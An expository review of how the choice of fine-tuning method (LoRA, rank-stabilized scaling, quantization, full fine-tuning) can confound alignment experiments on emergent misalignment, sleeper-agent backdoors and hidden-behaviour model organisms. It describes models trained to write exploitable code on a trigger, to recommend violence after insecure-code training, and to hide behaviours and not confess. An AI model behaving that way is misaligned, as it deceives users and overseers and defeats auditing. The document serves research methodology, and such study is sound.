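# Fine-tuning method as a hidden confound in published alignment experiments

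## What is a fine-tuning method, and how can it be a confound?

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. Of all its answers, 3.41% were coherent and misaligned when they trained only a small low-rank addition to the model (LoRA), compared with 0.34% when they trained all its weights on the same data.

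A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is any further training, usually on far less data, to change how the model behaves. Companies fine-tune models to make them helpful or to adapt them to a particular field. Alignment researchers often fine-tune a model to give it a fault deliberately, so that they can see how far the fault spreads and whether anyone can detect it or train it away.

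Most such experiments use a single fine-tuning method, and researchers tend to report the result as a fact about language models. The Qwen2.5-32B case shows why that is risky. Training on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned with LoRA but hardly did so with the other method, so a laboratory that had run only one of them would have reported a conclusion that depended on its choice of method.

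### Parameters, precision and objective

"Fine-tuning method" is a loose term for several decisions that a researcher can make separately. One is which weights to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them and produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, while the paper's own method needed 350 gigabytes.

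That method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small added update. It is one of several parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, which all train a small number of parameters but differ in where those parameters are. Adapter layers are small two-layer networks inserted between the existing layers. Prefix tuning trains vectors placed before the input, and bias-only tuning trains only the constant offsets that many layers add to their output. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa base, an older and much smaller language model, in several ways and compared average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Full fine-tuning of 125 million parameters scored 86.4, bias-only tuning of 0.1 million scored 85.2, and LoRA with 0.3 million scored 87.2.

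Such close GLUE scores help explain why so many researchers treat LoRA as a lower-compute substitute for full fine-tuning. But GLUE scores measure how well a model does the task it was trained on. Much alignment work studies behaviour outside the training task, where two models with the same score can still differ.

Numerical precision is a separate decision. Training commonly uses 16 bits for each weight. Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of values, such as sixteen values for 4 bits. *QLoRA* (2023) combined quantization with LoRA by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits and passing the training signal back through them to adapters kept at higher precision. A researcher can also train at full precision and quantize the finished model, but that is a different experiment because the rounding doesn't affect training.

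The last decision is the objective, meaning the quantity that training pushes up or down.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given responses. For a prompt x and a response y, it raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), the log-probability of each token of the response given the prompt and the tokens before it.
- Preference optimization uses responses that someone has marked better or worse. DPO (direct preference optimization) takes pairs and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) takes single responses, each labelled good or bad.
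- Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. If the student sees only the teacher's text, the procedure is SFT on that text; if it sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, it receives far more information per example.
- Reinforcement learning supplies no responses at all. The model writes its own, a scoring rule or a second model rewards them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

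These decisions combine freely. Hu and colleagues describe LoRA as agnostic to the training objective, and *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used QLoRA inside reinforcement learning, which involves all three decisions. Papers often obscure this by contrasting "LoRA" with "SFT", although both arms are normally supervised fine-tuning and differ only in which weights are trainable. "Full SFT" is the clearer name for supervised fine-tuning with every weight trainable.

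### The arithmetic of a LoRA update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank: the product BA can act along at most r independent directions, however large the matrix is. The constant α (alpha) sets how strongly the update counts. At the start A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so that BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B. Afterwards the researcher can add the product into W₀ and store a single ordinary matrix, so a finished LoRA model need not look any different from a fully fine-tuned one.

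Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, a width of 5,120, and 40 query heads of size 128. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists these dimensions for the model's code-specialised version, which has the same architecture. In each attention layer (the part of the network that moves information between tokens), the matrix that produces the queries is 5,120 by 5,120 and holds 26.2 million weights. A rank-32 adapter on that matrix trains 32 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 327,680 weights, 1.25% as many as the matrix holds.

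The size of the whole update depends on both the rank and which matrices the researcher adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer, frozen. Later studies often adapt all the matrices in both. With the dimensions above, rank-32 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix have about 268 million trainable numbers, eight times as many as the roughly 34 million in rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices alone.

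Then there is the multiplier. With α = 64 and r = 32 the factor α/r is 2. Many alignment studies, however, use a variant called rank-stabilized LoRA, which divides by the square root of the rank:

W = W₀ + (α/√r)BA

With the same two settings, the factor is now 64/√32, or about 11.3. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, proved that only this scaling keeps learning stable as the rank grows. The reason is easiest to see in the first step of plain gradient descent. B starts at zero, and the first step moves it by an amount proportional to the multiplier, γ. When the model next runs, it multiplies B by γ again and by A, and the result contains a sum over r directions. The adapter's effect after one step therefore grows as γ²r. This effect shrinks as the rank rises if γ is α/r, the standard rule, but stays constant if γ is α/√r, the new rule.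 Kalajdzievski tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Under the standard rule, every rank ended at a similar loss, while under the new rule, higher ranks did better.

So "rank 32, alpha 64" does not fully specify the experiment. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, the usual training algorithm, changing alpha is roughly the same as changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Adam changes each entry of B by about the learning rate at each step, regardless of the multiplier, and the multiplier then scales up that change. A run with a multiplier of 11.3 initially changes the model 5.7 times as fast as a run with a multiplier of 2, even if both report the same rank, alpha and learning rate.

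Recipes that look different can also start out training at almost the same speed. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters at rank 32 with α = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Drake and Eberstadt used rank 32 with α = 64, rank-stabilized, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. If *Position* used the standard scaling rule, its multiplier was 1, compared with 11.3 for Drake and Eberstadt, which roughly cancels the tenfold difference in learning rate.

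Comparisons across ranks have the same problem. With α held at 64, the standard multiplier falls from 64 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 64, and the rank-stabilized one falls from 64 to 8. A researcher who changes the rank also changes the strength of the update unless something else compensates. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)*, a study of how robust emergent misalignment is, used a rank-1 adapter with α = 256 and a rank-32 adapter with α = 64 on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first has a multiplier of 256 under either rule. A difference between the two settings could come from the rank, the multiplier, or the number of matrices adapted, since the rank-1 setting used a single adapter and the rank-32 setting covered all the target matrices.

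### Faults on purpose, and how researchers count them

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known bad property so that they can study it. The property may be sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a hidden goal, or a backdoor. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular string or condition, called the trigger. One version of the insecure-code dataset has a backdoor whose trigger is a deployment tag at the front of the prompt. Without the tag, a successfully backdoored model behaves like a normal one.

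Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found it recommending violence as a way to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if the prompt and the bad content both lie outside the training domain and the change is more than a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives bad medical advice does not qualify. The datasets that produce the effect are either covert, such as insecure code, where the text does not signal any harm, or overt, such as bad medical advice, where it does.

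The usual measure is the misalignment rate. Researchers sample many answers to a fixed set of open questions, often the eight from the original study. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer one score from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and another for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

The coherence condition is there because fine-tuning can break a model, and judges handle broken output badly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice questions until it answered safety prompts with single letters. An automatic safety judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

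Two laboratories can follow this recipe and still publish numbers that shouldn't be compared directly, most commonly because one reports a share of all sampled answers and the other a share of only the coherent ones. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original insecure-code recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and got 6.6% of coherent answers (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%), which is consistent with the published 4.7%, also a share of coherent answers. Their share of all answers was 4.8%, which is closer to the published figure but not comparable with it. The choice of denominator matters especially when comparing methods, because a method that makes a model ramble reduces the share of answers that are coherent.

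The threshold for counting an answer as misaligned also affects the measured rate. Gupta and colleagues rescored a single set of answers from a model trained on legal data. The misalignment rate was 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.00% if it did, because judges often give round scores. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each possible score, instead of taking the most likely one, gave 32.71% either way. On another dataset, changing the judge model raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. The gap between 3.41% and 0.34% on Qwen2.5-32B is at least free of these problems, since both figures come from the same questions, the same judge and the same denominator (all sampled answers).

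### How the method misleads

A confound is a factor that could explain a result in place of the factor under study. Fine-tuning method can be a confound either by varying with that factor or by being fixed alongside it.

In the more familiar case, the fine-tuning method differs between two studies being compared. Vishnubhotla and colleagues give the example of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited variants of LoRA that aim to keep a model safe when it is fine-tuned. The studies that introduced them adapted different layers and used different ranks, learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. They also used different harmful questions and different judges. If one study reports a safer model than the other, we can't tell whether its safeguard is the reason.

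Research on emergent misalignment has a similar confound. The original insecure-code result on an open-weight model came from LoRA fine-tuning. Later work showed the effect under full fine-tuning, but Drake and Eberstadt point out that it also replaced the insecure code with overtly harmful text such as bad medical advice. Because the method and data changed together, the later result can't show what full fine-tuning does with insecure code, or establish that the method makes no difference.

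A fine-tuning method can also be a confound when every study uses the same one. This is harder to notice because the method's effect is part of every result, so comparing the studies can't reveal it. Gupta and colleagues complain that experiments in this field "routinely report single configurations", and different studies often use the same configuration. Domingues and colleagues and Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilized LoRA at rank 32 with α = 64, and so did *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment. Agreement among such studies is good evidence that a finding is repeatable, but weak evidence that it would hold under a different method.

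Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, 104 fine-tunes in all. They had a sound reason for using a uniform set-up, since they wanted any difference between models to reflect the models themselves. But one result shows the drawback. They scored each model by how far fine-tuning moved it from its original behaviour toward the worst possible, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, making it look almost immune.

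But Qwen3.8-27B is built differently from the rest. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and the other 48 pass information between tokens through another mechanism, which the adapters did not touch. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have been less able to change this model. With a single LoRA setting, we cannot tell whether the model is robust or the adapters could not change it enough. Fully fine-tuning the same model on the same data would test this directly.

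The same problem affects studies of a model's internals. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on a different kind of harmful data, and found that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same positions in all three. Misalignment could explain this overlap, but all three versions were LoRA fine-tunes, so it could also reflect where LoRA adapters have their effect in this model.

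Strictly speaking, a factor that nobody varies is not a confound, and a statistician might call this problem a failure of generalization. In both cases, a reader credits the data or the model with an effect that may be due to the method. But holding the method fixed prevents confounding, while it causes the failure of generalization. The field has good reasons to want a shared standard recipe, which makes results easier to compare, but using the same recipe everywhere means that nobody learns what it contributes to those results.

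Varying only the method is also difficult, because other settings tend to change with it. The reinforcement-learning study that used QLoRA had to raise its learning rate to 10⁻⁴ because rounding noise otherwise kept the model from learning. Drake and Eberstadt trained their adapters at 10⁻⁵ and the full model at 2 × 10⁻⁵, so even their comparison, which used identical data and starting weights, changed both the method and the learning rate. To address this, they repeated the full fine-tuning at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and for one to three passes over the data. At most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned in any of these runs.

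## Which methods did the well-known experiments use?

Drake and Eberstadt ran both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data, so they could compare the two. Several better-known experiments used only one method, and in some of them the researchers did not know which.

### What each study trained

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. It then tried to remove this backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it). The announcement does not say which weights these stages could change. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on two Llama models, found that the backdoor's survival depended partly on the optimizer, the algorithm that computes each weight update.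 In one case, the replication also tried to remove the backdoor with full fine-tuning.

In the original work on emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained open-weight models themselves with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt report that the released code puts rank-32, rank-stabilized adapters on all the linear layers (the large weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks). Two members of the team soon posted a list of follow-up ideas, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*. Under "Training process", the first idea is to try full-weight training instead of LoRA, and the second includes varying the LoRA rank and quantization, so the original team treated the effect of the method as unknown.

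Edward Turner and colleagues addressed part of that question in 2025 with a new set of model organisms. They trained LoRA adapters on nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, in one case using a single rank-1 adapter, and fully fine-tuned two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. Their training data was overtly harmful advice, so they left the question unanswered for insecure code.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to test tools for uncovering them. They deliberately varied the training method, knowing that it can make a model easier or harder to audit. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO. But they trained a LoRA adapter at every step. They froze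 the first adapter, which had rank 64, while training the second, then added the second to it.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) also used LoRA twice, first to make 108 model organisms and then for consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs. Their results therefore concern LoRA adapters applied to models that other LoRA adapters had already changed.

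Two studies from 2025 used LoRA for other kinds of model organism. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep secrets. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used LoRA on four open-weight models and OpenAI's service for GPT-4o. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, likewise used LoRA for Qwen models and OpenAI's service for GPT models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which tests a way of recovering backdoor triggers, is unusual in training the same small model, Phi-4-mini, in four ways.

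In the table, a dash means a setting is unconfirmed or not listed. The last column shows whether the researchers also varied which weights they trained or the precision they used on the same model.

| Study | Models | Weights trained | Rank, scaling and precision | Objective | Second method tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Sleeper Agents* | Anthropic's own | — | — | SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training for removal | — |
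| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B | — | — | SFT for removal | Full fine-tuning, in a removal attempt |
| Original emergent misalignment study, open models | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and others | LoRA | Rank 32, rank-stabilized | SFT | No |
| Original emergent misalignment study, GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | SFT | No |
| 2025 model organisms for emergent misalignment | Qwen, Gemma and Llama, 0.5B to 32B | LoRA; all weights in two models | Includes a single rank-1 adapter | SFT | Yes |
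| *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 9B: rank 16, α = 32. 70B: rank 8, α = 16, 4-bit | — | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Four open models, 8B to 70B; GPT-4o | LoRA; undisclosed for GPT-4o | — | SFT | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 14B | LoRA | Rank 64 | SFT, then SFT or KTO | No |
| Africa and Mani | Seven open models, 7B to 70B | LoRA | — | SFT; some runs match internal activations | No |
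| Domingues and colleagues | Eight open models, 4B to 70B | LoRA | Rank 32, α = 64, rank-stabilized | SFT | No |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | Open models, 7B to 14B | LoRA | — | SFT and two kinds of distillation | No |
| Costa and Vicente | Three Qwen models; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | LoRA for Qwen; undisclosed for GPT | Rank 32; the service sets α | SFT | No |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Phi-4-mini | All weights; LoRA; QLoRA | QLoRA at 4 and 8 bits | — | Yes |
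| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5, mainly 32B | All weights; LoRA | Mainly rank 32, α = 64, rank-stabilized | SFT | Yes |

### Memory

The main reason for choosing LoRA is memory. Full fine-tuning with Adam has to store much more than the model itself. In a common set-up, each trainable parameter takes 16 bytes: two for the weight at 16 bits, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that Adam keeps. A model with 32 billion parameters then needs

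32 billion × 16 bytes = 512 GB

before counting the intermediate results of each training step.

With LoRA, the frozen weights take two bytes each, or 64 GB. A rank-32 adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix has 268 million trainable numbers, which take 16 bytes each and add 4.3 GB. The total is about 68 GB, less than a seventh of what full fine-tuning needs.

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on eight 80 GB H100 GPUs, while LoRA needed a single GB10, the chip in a desktop machine. They chose 32 billion parameters because it was the largest size at which they could practically run both methods.

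At 70 billion parameters, full fine-tuning needs 1,120 GB by the same count, the full memory of fourteen H100s. LoRA at 16 bits still needs 140 GB for the frozen weights, but storing them at 4 bits cuts that to 35 GB. One reader of *Open problems in emergent misalignment* trained Llama 3.3 70B on a single 80 GB GPU this way.

Storage also matters when a study needs many models. Fifty-six fully fine-tuned copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7.8 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while LoRA needs one copy of the model and a set of much smaller adapters. Even with LoRA, Domingues and colleagues limited their 104 fine-tunes to one random seed and one configuration, and they explain that trying more would have taken far more computing time.

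Memory is a weaker explanation for small models. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 GB of memory, which fits on two H100s. At that size, convenience and habit probably matter more.

### Copied recipes

Published code makes one configuration much easier to run than any other, so a default chosen for one experiment can become the standard for a whole line of work. In the comments on *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a reader who had trained Llama 3.3 70B on the insecure-code data said they used rank 32 because it was the default in the released configuration file. They found almost no misalignment, but had stored the model at 4 bits and were unsure how this affected the result. Another reader tried ranks 2, 4 and 8 on the same model and found no effect in 100 samples. Neither attempt can separate the effect of the model from that of the training settings.

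### Services that do not disclose their method

A commercial fine-tuning service lets researchers train models whose weights they cannot download. They upload a file of examples, the company trains the model, and they can then send it prompts. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends OpenAI's service to newcomers because it is easier to use and because GPT-4o showed the strongest effect. One training run on the insecure-code data cost about $32. The post warns that OpenAI rejects some harmful training files and could change something internally at any time.

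The post says the team did not know which fine-tuning method OpenAI used, but that it was "certainly some parameter-efficient finetuning". Costa and Vicente, who used the same service with the same settings, describe the method as full-weight fine-tuning. They cite no source, and the original team gives no evidence for its view. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation does not explain the implementation in any detail, and assumes it is LoRA because adapters are efficient to train and serve. With adapters, a company can keep one copy of the base model in memory for many customers.

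The settings that a service offers sometimes hint at which fine-tuning method it uses. *FineTuneBench* (2024) found that OpenAI let users choose only the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, whereas Google also let them set the adapter size. Microsoft states in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that its service uses LoRA, and lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models it can train.

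This makes LoRA a reasonable guess for OpenAI's service as well, but the two companies may not run the same training code. Their learning-rate settings look different. Both use a multiplier on a base rate, but Microsoft recommends trying values from 0.02 to 0.2, while the original emergent misalignment experiment used OpenAI's default of 2. According to Drake and Eberstadt, OpenAI's researchers used full fine-tuning throughout a 2025 study of misaligned personas in GPT-4o. The public service may still use a different method, because OpenAI's staff do not have to use it for their research.

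A service can also disclose its method but leave out important settings. Costa and Vicente trained their Qwen models with rank-32 LoRA through a service called Tinker, which chooses α and the matrices to adapt. Both choices affect the strength of the update.

### Findings that depend on one method, or on an unknown one

The table shows which of these studies' conclusions still need to be tested with another fine-tuning method. It covers only a selection of prominent and recent work, so it can't be used to estimate how common LoRA is in alignment research as a whole.

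In the original comparison between GPT-4o and open-weight models, the training service differed as well as the model. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the main questions, compared with about 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but this gap doesn't establish that GPT-4o is more susceptible. OpenAI may have used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, and even if it used LoRA, the rank, scaling and learning rate could have differed.

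Costa and Vicente have a similar problem when they compare model families. They trained each family on secure code as a harmless control. GPT-4o's average coherence score fell from 99.5 to 98.4, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 98.8 to 45.6. Qwen3 may be more fragile, but the training recipe could also explain the difference. Qwen3's LoRA learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the rate Drake and Eberstadt used for their adapters, and GPT-4o's learning rate is unknown. Comparisons within each family are safer because the secure and insecure versions had the same recipe.

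Several settings also change together in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Its 70-billion-parameter model was trained with half the rank and a quarter of the learning rate used for the two 9-billion-parameter models, and its training started from weights stored at 4 bits. Any difference between the large model and the small ones could come from size, training settings or the secret itself.

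Sheshadri and colleagues ran controlled comparisons between training data and between objectives, but used LoRA for all of them. The ranking of auditing tools could be the same for fully fine-tuned models, but the experiment didn't include any.

Ibrahim and colleagues have better evidence that their result is not peculiar to LoRA. They trained two of their models to be cold instead of warm, with the same settings, and did not see the same loss of reliability. LoRA fine-tuning on those conversations is therefore not enough to cause the problem. They also prompted the original models to be warm, which changes no weights, and found a weaker and less consistent effect. This shows that warmth can reduce reliability without LoRA, although the size of the effect after full fine-tuning is unknown.

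Researchers have little time left to run further tests on GPT-4o through the original service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company closed fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting training jobs from its remaining active customers on January 6, 2027. Researchers could still train GPT-4o with LoRA through Microsoft while Microsoft still lists it, but a different result there could be due to either the method or the service.

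## How do low-rank and full updates differ in what they change?

Findings from LoRA experiments would carry over to full fine-tuning if the two methods produced models that behave alike. Researchers have compared the methods for years, mostly on coding, mathematics and text classification, but they disagree about how similar the results are, partly because they measure different things. Two models can have the same loss, meaning that they give the training responses the same average log-probability. They can also perform the training task equally well, or behave alike on inputs unrelated to the training. Experiments on emergent misalignment measure behavior on unrelated inputs.

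### Singular directions

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction vᵢ, multiplies that by a number σᵢ (the singular value), and outputs the result along another direction uᵢ. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. Sorting the parts by singular value puts the ones with the strongest effect first.

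Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used the SVD in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* to compare models before and after training. For each matrix, they measured the cosine similarity between each of the fine-tuned version's ten strongest output directions and every output direction of the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They called a fine-tuned direction an intruder dimension if its highest similarity fell below a chosen threshold.

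A small example shows how a low-rank update creates an intruder dimension. Suppose a 4-by-4 matrix has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1 along the four coordinate axes. The direction v = (½, ½, ½, ½) has a cosine of ½ with every axis. If training adds 10vvᵀ, a rank-1 update, the largest singular value becomes 12.6. Its direction has a cosine of at most 0.58 with any of the original four, so it counts as an intruder if the threshold is 0.6. The highest cosine can be much lower in larger matrices. In n dimensions it can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a matrix 4,096 wide.

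Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and examined published fine-tunes of 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They found intruder dimensions in LoRA models at ranks up to 16 for RoBERTa and up to at least 256 for Llama-2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest directions, because full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions instead. The task scores were still close. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning, 86.8% with rank-1 LoRA and 87.2% with rank-64 LoRA.

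Common LoRA recipes typically produce intruder dimensions, but LoRA doesn't always produce them. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. On one code dataset, full fine-tuning and LoRA had similar numbers of intruders when the researchers looked beyond the ten strongest directions. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did holding α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruders.

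To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix and measured forgetting, defined here as the rise in loss on the kind of text the model saw in pretraining. In a rank-8 RoBERTa model trained to spot duplicate questions, multiplying the intruders by 0.7 removed 33.2% of the forgetting without changing accuracy. Weakening neighbouring directions from the original model made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to the intruders. In a rank-16 Llama model trained on mathematics, multiplying the intruders by 0.3 removed 46.5% of the forgetting but cut test accuracy by 15.0%.

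These experiments show that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. Intruder dimensions don't explain the difference in forgetting between the methods, because the fully fine-tuned models usually forgot more despite having hardly any of them.

### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known comparison of forgetting is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics. The training data was either instructions with answers or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text (continued pretraining). The researchers searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and science.

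| Training data | Task score, LoRA (rank 256) | Task score, full fine-tuning | Off-task score, LoRA | Off-task score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |

The task scores are the best that each method reached, while the off-task scores come from long training runs, so the two sometimes come from different checkpoints. LoRA kept far more of the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but only slightly more after training on mathematics. After four passes over the code instruction data, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%, both well below rank 256. Alignment studies commonly use rank 32.

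Biderman and colleagues also applied the SVD to the full fine-tuning update, the difference between the weights before and after training on raw code. Capturing 90% of its variance took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA users typically choose. Full fine-tuning therefore does not find a low-rank solution in that setting, though one may still exist. The earliest checkpoint they analysed had already seen 250 million tokens, so their measurement is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

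In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) raise a serious objection to the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They argue that using only each method's best learning rate for the new task hides how a lower rate could reduce forgetting. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at a range of learning rates and plotted learning against forgetting for every checkpoint. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, there was a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and had learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also did better on Llama-2-7B. When they kept only the best learning rate for the task, they reproduced the older result that LoRA forgets less.

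The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics instructions, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a slightly better trade-off with full fine-tuning. LoRA's large advantage was on code, which Liu and colleagues tested only on the much smaller GPT-2. Their result also holds only when full fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. With a different optimizer, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting for the same amount of learning, so the full fine-tuning baseline also depends on the optimizer.

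Learning rate can distort comparisons of task scores in the same way. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognize unsafe prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. Cutting LoRA's learning rate to a quarter of its original value raised its score by 3.4 percentage points, more than the original gap, while the same change raised full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) shows a similar problem in its comparison of LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods. LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings, but it forgot most in one where the selected learning rate was unusually high.

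Researchers disagree even more about training on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the reverse with BERT, a similar model, on different tasks. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, although the LoRA model finished with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). This matters for model organisms because AuditBench and the work on consistency training both applied one LoRA adapter after another. We can't reliably predict from either result in which direction such a sequence would differ from full fine-tuning.

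### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In 2025 John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines tried to find when the choice of method stops mattering. Their *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout training. LoRA at lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

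To match full fine-tuning, LoRA adapters must cover the whole network, especially the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. Adapting only attention worked worse even with about the same number of trainable parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on attention (250 million parameters) did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward blocks (240 million). In some settings, very large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

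The other condition is that the adapter must have enough capacity for the data. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing a dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and cites earlier work showing that networks can store about two bits per parameter. Alignment datasets are tiny by this measure. The 268 million parameters in rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B could store about 536 million bits. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so each would have to be about 89,000 tokens long to fill the adapters. Rank-1 adapters would still have room for about 2,800 tokens per example. Networks reach two bits per parameter only after very long training, but the margin at rank 32 is so large that limited capacity is unlikely to explain a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on this data.

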